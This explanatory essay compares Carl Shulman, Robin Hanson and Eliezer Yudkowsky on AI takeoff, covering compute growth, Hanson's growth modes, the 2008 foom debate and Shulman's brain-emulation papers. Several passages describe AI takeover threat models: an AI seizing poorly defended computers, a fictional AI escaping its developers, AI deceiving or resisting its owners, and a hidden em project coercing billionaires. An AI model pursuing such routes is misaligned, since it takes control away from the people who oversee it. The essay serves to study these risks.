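# Carl Shulman on AI takeoff and catastrophic risk, compared with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

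## Who the three thinkers are and what they disagree about

Carl Shulman, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky are researchers who have written since the 2000s about takeoff, the period when AI reaches human ability and then passes it. Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff inside a single AI project, with human extinction as the default result. Hanson expects AI to grow out of many small inventions across the whole economy, with plenty of warning. Shulman, the least known of the three, ties AI progress to measurable inputs, chiefly computing power and research effort. He expects large economic effects before AI reaches human level and a very fast acceleration around that point.

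### Three careers

Hanson (born 1959) came to AI from physics. According to Wescott (2016), in *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, he changed direction after reading two papers as a graduate student in Chicago, one on hypertext publishing and one on artificial intelligence. He moved to Silicon Valley to pursue both subjects and, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. At 34, with two young children, he quit his job to study for a doctorate in social science at Caltech, because he felt that nobody took his ideas seriously without one. He is now an associate professor of economics at George Mason, and was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. Since 1988 he has promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices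 serve as forecasts. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would.

Yudkowsky (born 1979) never attended college, and Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* calls him an autodidact. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 he had concluded that aligning such an AI (getting it to share human values) would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. His blog posts gave rise to the community site LessWrong. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In September 2025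 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved.

According to EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*, Shulman (born around 1982) has a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and has worked for a law firm and the hedge fund Clarium Capital. He was a research fellow at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and then, like Hanson, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also directed careers research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, and became an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists work by him on machine ethics, and on arms control under an intelligence explosion, from as early as 2009.

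Shulman came to the subject by surveying possible disasters. He went through the scientific fields one by one, then the industries in the American economic statistics, then other people's lists of threats, and put the candidates in a large spreadsheet. Most looked less serious once he checked them. The death of all honeybees, for instance, would reduce humanity's food supply only slightly. Nuclear war, biological weapons and AI still looked more serious, and he ended up working mostly on AI. Patel's 2023 interview with him, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, was only his second podcast, but many of Patel's earlier guests had credited Shulman with a lot of their biggest ideas.

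Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, made the same point half in jest. In a 2021 online discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky asked how independently Shulman, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy had reached their opinions. Cotra answered that little of what Open Philanthropy thought was independent of Carl, "the source of all opinions". Shulman said that he had worked out the arguments from brain evolution and from the make-up of the economy himself, and that Christiano had heard some of the evolutionary points from him and found others on his own. If several forecasters agree because they all learned from Shulman, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

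### The terms of the debate

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It could be fast or slow, and many actors could share in it or only one.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that each improvement comes sooner than the last. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose thesis Yudkowsky restates in a later paper: a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the machines vastly exceed human intelligence. The process is like a savings account whose interest rate rises every time the balance doubles. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits into eight months, so the pattern cannot continue indefinitely. Shulman accepts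 this, and told Patel that such a sequence runs out very quickly as it meets physical limits. Foom is the informal name for a very fast takeoff by a single AI project, the scenario that Yudkowsky defended and Hanson disputed in a 2008 debate.

Shulman and Yudkowsky worry most about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity by force or deception. The takeover might kill everyone, but even if it left people unharmed, they would no longer have a say in how the world is run.

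Compute is the number of computer operations available for training or running AI. Effective compute adjusts that number for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result counts as doubling the compute.

### Where effective compute comes from

Effective compute grows when developers spend more on chips, when chips give more operations per dollar, and when better algorithms get more out of each operation. These gains multiply, so a laboratory that doubles its budget, buys chips that give twice as many operations per dollar, and halves the operations its training method needs increases its effective compute eightfold.

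In 2023, Shulman gave Patel a rate for each channel, using data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. Budgets for big training runs were doubling about every six months and hardware efficiency about every two years. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling in less than a year, though that figure rested mainly on tests of image recognition. Together, these rates imply at least three and a half doublings a year, or more than elevenfold growth. Roughly half of the doublings came from increased spending.

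Growth in spending is also the source of AI progress that must run out first. Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at 50 to 100 million dollars. Ten doublings from 100 million would bring the cost to about 100 billion, and at six months each they would take five years. Shulman thought the industry could get that far largely by switching existing chip factories to AI, but that a trillion-dollar training run would require new factories. If software progress stalled and the whole build-up still didn't produce AI that can speed up research, progress would slow to the pace of general economic and population growth. Because the redirection of resources into AI is, in his words, "a one-time thing", Shulman concentrated his probability for advanced AI on the ten years after 2023 rather than spreading it evenly over the century.

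Shulman pointed out to Patel that the channels overlap. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute is now needed to reach an old benchmark score. But a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and some efficiency gains appear only in models too large for a poorer laboratory to train. Some of the measured software progress therefore results from greater spending.

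### Five questions

The three men disagree about what drives AI progress, how fast takeoff will be, whether it will happen within one project or across the whole economy, how much visible change will come before it, and how likely catastrophe is.

Shulman studies what drives progress by measuring how output responds to input. When someone says that research is meeting diminishing returns, he looks for data on how many doublings of output come with each doubling of input. Yudkowsky also reasons about returns. He calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains when it puts its present thinking into larger brains, faster brains or better designs. But he gives single discoveries a larger role than Shulman does, and in 2021 Cotra read him as still expecting one or a few innovations to have very large effects. Hanson draws on the history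 of technology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that most innovation comes from many small advances, with a bigger one once in a while. The performance of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 rises fairly smoothly, and even a big idea usually needs many small ones around it before it works. He thinks intelligence is similarly made up of many tools, most of them good for something fairly specific.

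The three disagree less about speed than their reputations suggest. Shulman wrote in 2021 that broadly human-level AI means an intelligence explosion "in less than a year". Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that fully general machine thought compounds very quickly once it exists. Hanson, who is known as the gradualist, describes an economy of ems (brain emulations) that doubles every month or so, and Wescott reports that the age of ems might last a year or two of calendar time. But Hanson doubts that such growth would begin suddenly and in one place.

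Foom is so alarming because it would happen in a single place. In Hanson's account of the argument, the change would be so fast and concentrated that nobody could do much about it once it started, so any precautions would have to come earlier. He gave this scenario some probability but thought that Yudkowsky and others overrated it. The disagreement matters because a project far ahead of everyone else, or its AI, could impose its will on them, whereas if many firms and countries advance together, each still has to trade and bargain with the rest.

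Whether people see trouble coming turns on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress arrives in a few large pieces. Suppose that human-level AI is on average two hundred years away. If it comes in one lump at a random moment, the chance is half a percent every year, next year included, and Hanson grants that somebody had better start work now. If it comes as the sum of many small advances, the date strays much less from the average and people can watch it approach. Hanson expects the small advances, and with them concrete signs of a problem before it is too late to act. (He also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century off. That forecast has aged badly, but the point about lumpiness does not depend on it.)

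Shulman expects the advance notice to be more commercial. He thinks "tons of economic value" is likely to leak out before human-level AI, from systems that are worse than people at general reasoning but have advantages such as enormous experience. Yudkowsky told Shulman that he expected business as usual in GDP, the total output of the economy, until shortly before the world ends. He allowed for some strangely powerful products a couple of years earlier but didn't predict them. So the two could agree about the last year and still disagree about the economy in the years before it.

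The three disagree most about catastrophe. MIRI describes human extinction as the default outcome if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. In 2023 remarks in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five. Hanson said in 2019 that AI did not threaten much more of the future's value than other scenarios do. But Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and expects the earth's future rulers to be rather unlike us. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree partly about which futures count as catastrophes.

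Shulman thinks algorithms will drive progress more than hardware once AI does the research. He told Patel that this is because a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can immediately run on every chip already in use. He also expects the largest pools of compute to pull ahead of the rest, so economic gains could be widespread early on and the takeoff could still end up concentrated among a few actors. His position is often described as hardware-limited (advanced AI waits mainly for cheaper or more plentiful computers) and economically distributed (many firms and countries share in the takeoff), but that description is only partly right.

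## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes two guest posts by Shulman, one by the economist James Miller, and the transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011.

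Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, that the two main routes to it were writing a mind by hand and copying a human brain, and that somebody should work on making such minds friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the probability that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. They also spent much of the debate disagreeing about how to forecast an event that has no close precedent.

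### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson argued from economic history, building on his 1998 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In it he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, going back two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had estimated it from population, reasoning that when most people live near subsistence, output rises with the number of people. For the years before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates.

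Hanson found that a few long eras, or growth modes, described the data well. In each mode the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace, and each was over a hundred times faster than the one before. A single smoothly accelerating curve fit the data less well, with an average error of 10 percent against less than 2 percent, and it reached infinity in 2004.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings during the mode | Speed-up over previous mode |
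|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

The row for animal brains tracks the size of the largest brains, which is not an economic quantity. Hanson included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not start until some land animal had hands and a human-sized brain.

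To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the past three. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by those speed-ups gives 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he gave a doubling time measured in days. He made a looser forecast in a blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, starting from the world economy's actual doubling time, then about fifteen years. He expected the economy to move from that rate to doubling every few weeks or less within about five years.

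The date was harder to estimate. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth had, the next mode would arrive in 2072. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson therefore called the next transition overdue but expected it only within a century or so.

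The paper also has a formula for how one mode gives way to the next. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. For farming Hanson estimated 2.4, a sharp break, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry he estimated 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better machines to farms, so growth in each economy increased growth in the other. He then sketched a next transition that is just as gradual and first becomes noticeable in 2041. Even so, within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

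These figures depend on the choice of model. A sum of four exponential curves fits the same data almost as well as Hanson's preferred three-mode model, and it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson also tested both models on data that stopped in 1900. The four-curve model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model forecast 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry 40 years too late.

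The preferred model has also done poorly since. Under it, the economy would have been moving toward a six-year doubling time around 2020, but world output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it about every 23 years. Putting 23 years into the table shrinks the jump from farming to industry to a factor of about 40, and the three jumps then give a next doubling time of between five weeks and seven months. Growth would still be astonishingly fast, but the forecast is no longer precise. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke off, Hanson gave a probability of one quarter to one half that it would.

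### Ems in a trading economy

The growth curves don't show what would cause the next jump. Hanson's main candidate was the em. He accepted most veteran AI researchers' view that success with hand-written programs was many decades away, while projections of existing trends put ems two to six decades away. Ems would also explain why growth could speed up so much. Factories can be built quickly, but the supply of skilled workers can't grow as fast. With ems, a firm that needs more engineers can run more copies. In the growth paper, Hanson mentions formal models in which computers replace most human labor and the economy doubles in a year or much less.

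In his post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described, from the investors' side, how the first working brain emulation, or em, might be developed. As long as an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs a trillion dollars, nobody funds it, because no group that controls that much money will believe the people asking for it. Once the price falls below a billion, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group produces an em that is sane and cooperative. Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

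The leader must then make its ems cheap. Hanson expected costs to fall easily by several orders of magnitude at first, mostly through many small improvements. Some project starts selling ems once they cost less than human workers in some profession, even though selling them risks more leaks. Regulators and customers take months or years to adjust. Different projects may be the first to emulate a brain, to sell ems, and to sell them cheaply. The winners make trillions, and a leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did. In his comments on the post, Shulman thought a project could go much further by copying a few loyal people into a workforce of millions.

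Hanson's reasons for expecting many winners did not depend on ems. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to build tools for improving its own tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a lead of many years in the most powerful invention of the century, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed.

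Hanson thought that even a trip forward in time to see a modern computer would not have helped Engelbart much. In his view, Engelbart had not missed some key idea, but tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users. No team can make them all, and it can't easily stop others from copying the ones it makes.

Hanson used the same reasoning to explain who gained from earlier transitions. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely because other species could neither trade with them nor learn from them. At Jane Street he estimated that farming spread about half through farmers moving outward and half through locals copying them and marrying into their families. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the industrial revolution, but it needed the rest of the economy to supply it and buy from it. As knowledge became easier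 to copy, the first movers' share of the gains shrank. Hanson listed other conditions that keep competitors close together, such as sharing technical standards, needing supplies from each other or owning large stakes in each other. For a project to take over the world, most of these conditions would have to fail at once.

### Yudkowsky's case for recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky thought that economic output was the wrong thing to plot. He described intelligence as a kind of optimization, which he defined as the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Car parts assembled at random would almost never form a vehicle, so a process that reliably produces cars must be doing a great deal of searching. The more improbable its products would otherwise be, the more powerful the process is. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes in this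 sense.

He then distinguished search processes from their products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that made them, but cats do not redesign natural selection. People invented agriculture and physics with the same kind of brain, and neither invention changed the brain's design. Sex changed how evolution works, and writing and science changed how people think, but such cases are rare and their effect on the search process is shallow. So in Yudkowsky's account, the power of the search process has stayed nearly constant throughout history while its products have accumulated ever faster.

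An AI that understands its own design would change this, because it could also improve the searcher. Such recursive self-improvement drives an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a laborer pushes it at a constant speed c, the distance grows linearly, x = ct. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially, x = x₀eᵏᵗ. He called this folding the curve in on itself. The products of human research already accumulate at an accelerating pace, so he expected an AI that fed its products back into its own design to improve much faster than an ordinary exponential.

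Yudkowsky argued that a weak AI can't improve itself at all, any more than a chimpanzee could rewrite its own brain, and that an AI whose improvements each lead to less than one further improvement soon stalls. Above that threshold, the improvements cascade. He thought only a narrow range of conditions would produce an outcome in between, with AI improving smoothly at a pace people could follow.

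Yudkowsky thought several features of computers made a leap more likely. An AI that acquires more machines can spread onto them at once, perhaps onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, whereas a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so a program that found out how to think well on such chips could think very fast. He expected the real foom to begin when the AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks, though he allowed that an earlier cascade might carry it to that point.

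Yudkowsky was less committed to a particular takeoff speed than readers often assume. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason for the process to fit human ideas of fast or slow. His argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years. He declined to calculate a trajectory because the AI's self-improvement would amplify the effect of every bottleneck or lucky insight.

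### Why one project could pull ahead

Many AIs that trade with one another could in principle go through an intelligence explosion together, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that a single AI would win. He based it on the difficulty of trading thoughts.

He began by arguing that any human skill depends on many specialized parts of the brain that pass information to one another. An AI that could do biological research as people do, forming new hypotheses and planning over years, would need most of the same machinery and could use it to learn many other jobs. He compared expecting a separate AI for each profession to expecting an economy that can manufacture only toasters.

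Yudkowsky also argued that AIs would have difficulty trading knowledge and improvements. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 could obtain standard data for a new AI system but could not buy ready-made understanding and plug it in. Even two AIs with identical code may store what they learn from seeing their first apple in different forms and be unable to swap it. He expected AIs with different designs to have more trouble exchanging knowledge, and more still exchanging improvements to the code that does their thinking. Most AIs would therefore find it easier to use an improvement themselves than to sell it. At Jane Street he compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other.

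An AI with a lead could then use it to get further ahead. An AI that seizes poorly defended computers can defend them against later rivals. One large mind may also do more with its hardware than many small ones, since its parts exchange far more information than people can exchange in words.

Yudkowsky set out which paths his theory allowed, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts of the time. He worried most about a crude AI that improves itself without anyone understanding it, reaches the level of a very smart human, and then explodes in intelligence. A carefully designed, friendly AI might improve itself more deliberately. He also allowed that researchers might push an AI all the way to average human ability with little help from the AI itself, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out researchers pushing an AI smoothly past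 the smartest humans with no explosion. He also ruled out a large population of specialized AIs growing together through trade, which was roughly what he took Hanson to expect.

### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky's main objection to the growth modes was that they extend a trend past the point where its cause changes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It had held for decades, but it was produced by human engineers whose neurons ran at the same speed throughout. If engineers thought a million times faster, chips should improve faster than the past trend. He also could not see why Hanson estimated a doubling time of one month for the economy regardless of what came next. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points might lower the doubling time to about seven years, while a self-improving AI should lower it to less than a month.

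Hanson replied that his figure was an average over innovations that nobody could yet identify. He also denied that he was merely extending a line. He argued that every forecast keeps some details and leaves out others, and he preferred to keep the ones that economists had found useful across many cases of growth and invention. Yudkowsky's concepts were new, and Hanson thought people should show that such concepts work on things they can observe before applying them to the distant future.

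Yudkowsky asked what concept, tested before human intelligence appeared, would have let anyone foresee its effects. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might well not have had enough evidence to make decent predictions. This is a limit on Hanson's method, because the two were arguing about an event of that size. But it does not support Yudkowsky's theory, which could be wrong in ways that nobody could have tested.

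Hanson tried to test whether changes to the search process matter most. If they do, he reasoned, the largest accelerations in history should follow them. Language and culture should have produced a much bigger jump than anything since, with writing and science next. In his data, however, the jumps to hunting, farming and industry are similar in size. Few early farmers could write, and what those few wrote did not help much with farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

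Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how quickly a process finds better designs. In his example, a new kind of wolf might spend 10 percent more energy and hunt 20 percent better. It would replace the old kind, and the land would then support fewer wolves, even though evolution had made progress. Hanson asked what data the theory did connect to, if not the historical record. Yudkowsky said that he needed only a rough fit because his conclusions were rough. That is a fair defense of the claim that faster minds will speed up research, but it is weak support for the claim that one project will overtake the world.

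Hanson also objected to the size of the predicted gain. As he understood the claim, an AI had to go from far less capable than one person to more capable than everyone together within about a week, a gain of over twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. He agreed that two things that speed each other up can in theory grow explosively, but argued that real economies have dozens of such loops running at once, along with diminishing returns, and that overall growth has usually been steadily exponential. Yudkowsky rejected the timetable. He imagined that it would take some years to bring the AI to the critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of improvement up to nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule), and the rest after that. This made the claim less extreme, but it also gave other projects years to follow the leader.

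At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a mind's ability depends more on its content or its architecture. Hanson thought that a capable mind is mostly content, meaning knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared it to New York, which has badly placed roads and pipes but would still beat a better-planned city in an empty desert because so many people already do useful things there. Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the basic design of the learner, mattered more. He guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, and he pointed to chimpanzees, which have brains much like ours but play no part in our economy. Hanson answered that people now owe most of their power to accumulated culture. He also asked why, if the right design did exist, only one project in a basement would have it when other people had the same computers. Yudkowsky replied that this was a separate question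 from how large the speed-up would be.

Yudkowsky also doubted that engineers could make an em a thousand times cheaper without understanding how its mind works. If they did understand it, he argued, they could make it smarter too, so a world of unimproved ems would last only briefly. Hanson said the early savings would come from cutting excess detail, since the first em would probably be simulated far more finely than necessary.

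### Returns on reinvested thinking

Five years after the posts, Yudkowsky tried to restate the argument in a form that evidence could settle. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky applied the same test to AI and described three cases.

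If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Suppose that work w produces a gain of only log(w), because good ideas become exponentially harder to find. An AI that does 1,000 units of work then gains 6.908 units, using natural logarithms. If it adds that gain to the original 1,000 units, the next result is 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one, and people might not think them worth building.

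A k slightly above 1 produces steady combustion. Yudkowsky attributed this case to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy already behaves this way. Billions of intelligent people reinvest what they discover, and growth has been roughly exponential. In this scenario, AIs do a small part of the world's mental work at first and more later, and growth rises gradually. Until late in the process, any single AI contributes little compared with everyone else.

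With k well above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky argued that human history is a poor guide here because an AI could improve its own mind in ways that people can't. People have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

The reactor also shows why delay matters. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of the fragments. Without those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, better software and rented servers are prompt returns because it can use them almost immediately, while new chip factories are delayed returns. Two AIs could get the same return on their investments and still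 take off at very different speeds, depending on whether they rely on prompt or delayed returns.

This was an advance on the 2008 posts, where Yudkowsky had said he could offer only qualitative predictions. In the 2013 paper he asked each side to write down its curve of returns and say what historical evidence would refute it. This brought him closer to the economists' way of working, since diminishing returns became a quantity to estimate, though he left the estimate as an open problem. A high k also doesn't determine who benefits. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that a global population of AIs, rather than a single AI, might pass the threshold. If they did so together, he would be right about the explosion and Hanson would be right about the trading economy.

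### How both views have changed since

Companies built AI by training large neural networks on enormous collections of text, not by scanning brains, the route Hanson favored, or by writing a mind by hand from a few deep insights, the route Yudkowsky favored. The result partly supports both sides of their dispute over content and architecture. The networks have fairly simple designs and depend on a vast stock of human writing, as Hanson's view of content would suggest. But a single general model learns from all that writing and can write code, translate and discuss medicine, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a market of specialists.

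Yudkowsky has done worse on trade. Developers now routinely adapt models trained by others or use one model's answers to train another, so AI projects can buy or copy much of the understanding that he thought they would have to produce themselves. Several companies have also stayed close behind the leaders. And language models first approached human ability through improvements made mostly by researchers, a path he had called unlikely. By his own scoring, this counts somewhat against him, but it does not test his further claim about what happens when the AI itself becomes good enough to do the research.

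Yudkowsky has drawn a different lesson from deep learning. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying human games and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since a simple design had overtaken much accumulated human knowledge in a single jump. Hanson answered that a large jump in one narrow task is little evidence about jumps across many tasks. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied, and he concluded that reality could be more extreme than he had argued.

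He did separate two ideas that the 2008 posts had treated as one. More hardware and longer training might make an AI much more capable without any self-improvement, and he said he was less certain how fast that would happen. He remained confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level would go on to superintelligence, and thought that a less capable one might too. In MIRI's summary of his conversations that year with Paul Christiano and others, he still defends a hard takeoff, arguing that nobody yet knows how to build general AI, that it will probably arrive unexpectedly, and that it will quickly become able to save or destroy the world. Christiano expected people to keep scaling up systems like GPT-3, with an impact that grows gradually and predictably.

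*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, puts less weight on the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares present the outcome as much easier to predict than the route, just as one can expect a strong chess program to beat an amateur without knowing its moves. They keep the old scenario of a single system from a single developer as an illustration, in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable that escapes and outmaneuvers everyone. The case for danger now rests mainly on the claim that developers grow AI systems whose goals they cannot choose.

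Hanson has changed his position less. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post responding to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of superintelligence.

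The success of language models did not change Hanson's mind about foom. In posts from 2023, including *AI Risk, Again*, he listed several things that would all have to go wrong. An AI whose owners had it improve itself would have to find a method far better than anyone else's, the method would have to keep working over a huge range, and the AI would have to acquire aims very different from its original ones, all while its owners failed to notice or stop it. He thought this combination very unlikely but was still willing to insure against it. He proposed that when an AI does harm, courts should multiply the damages for each foom-like condition that contributed, such as self-improvement, deception or resistance to its owners.

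## Shulman's early papers on brain emulation and hardware limits

Shulman entered the 2008 debate through Hanson's scenario. He thought ems probably wouldn't arrive before other kinds of AI, but he assumed for the sake of argument that they would, and asked whether firms would go on trading them peacefully. In two guest posts and a paper, he argued that a project whose workers are software might get much further ahead than Hanson allowed, because it can copy its workers and choose which ones to copy. In 2010 he and Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had co-written a technical roadmap for brain emulation, also studied the more general question of how takeoff would differ depending on whether advanced AI was held back by computers or by algorithms.

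### Researchers who run on computers

Shulman's first guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), starts with a project that has just become able to run an em for less than a skilled person earns. Until then the project has relied on perhaps a few thousand human scientists of uneven quality, but now it can copy its best engineer. It can run one copy at high speed to learn an unfamiliar subject, then duplicate the trained copy as many times as its computers allow. Expert labor is no longer scarce, and further progress depends on the amount of computing hardware.

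Shulman put this into a small model. In it, s is the project's stock of knowledge in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware it has, and e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project runs h × e researchers at a time, so its knowledge grows at the rate ds/dt = h × e. Efficiency e depends on s, because what the researchers learn lets each unit of hardware run more ems. Hardware stays fixed in the short run.

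Suppose, for illustration, that the project has built up 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge. With 1,000 ems, it needs ten years to double that knowledge, but with hardware for a million ems it needs less than four days. If twice the knowledge lets the same computers run twice as many ems, the next doubling takes just as long, because two million ems have 20,000 researcher-years to add. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if the number of ems the computers can run rises by only 40 percent each time, and half as long if that number quadruples.

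Shulman pointed out that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between knowledge and efficiency. He expected the leader to aim for an explosion and thought it could get one with enough hardware. In his equation, however, extra hardware only speeds up the process. A doubling that takes ten years on a small cluster takes days on a large one, but if returns diminish steeply enough to make each doubling slower than the last, they do so on any amount of hardware. His evidence about returns was indirect. A few thousand people would still be making good progress when ems became cheap enough to use, so he thought millions of copies of the best of them should make far more, even with diminishing returns.

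He also thought the leader would find the hardware. A government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems at normal human speed. If the state discovered a private firm's project, it would probably take the technology. A firm that stayed hidden could have its ems produce music, games and books, and sell them through an ordinary website without saying who made them. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server time to offer, and persuade them with promises or threats.

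Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. He replied that a firm that can make ems for less than they sell for will earn profits, but that wealth doesn't give it an advantage at finding new ways to get wealth, and everyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research. Hanson answered that the true cost to a firm of using an em in its own lab is the rent someone else would have paid for it. He argued that if supplying oneself were such an advantage, firms would do well to merge into conglomerates, but conglomerates usually do worse than separate firms. James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

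Shulman replied that at first only the leader would know how to make cost-effective ems, so it would get far more from each dollar of research than anyone else would. If it rented the ems out, it would risk letting competitors copy the design and end its monopoly. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore have reason to keep its ems in-house and improve them. Shulman was also doubtful about borrowing, because a debtor whose intelligence explosion succeeded would be beyond the reach of any court, and its creditors would have to rely on its honor.

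Hanson's point about rent is right for a market in which anyone can hire ems. No such market exists before the first sale, and Shulman's argument depends only on that period lasting long enough. A few months of secrecy could be decisive if knowledge doubles every few days, but even the lead of about a year that Hanson thought plausible would matter much less if each doubling takes years.

### Eviction and obedience

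Hanson expected em wages to fall to near subsistence, which for an em means the rent on the computer that runs it. As long as an em earns more than that, somebody can profit by making another copy. In his next post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman wrote that a slightly more productive em could outbid the others for hardware, and they would lose their computers and stop existing. Training would speed up this turnover. Ems at subsistence can't spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor would pay for one copy to learn a new skill and then replace the untrained copies with copies of the trained one.

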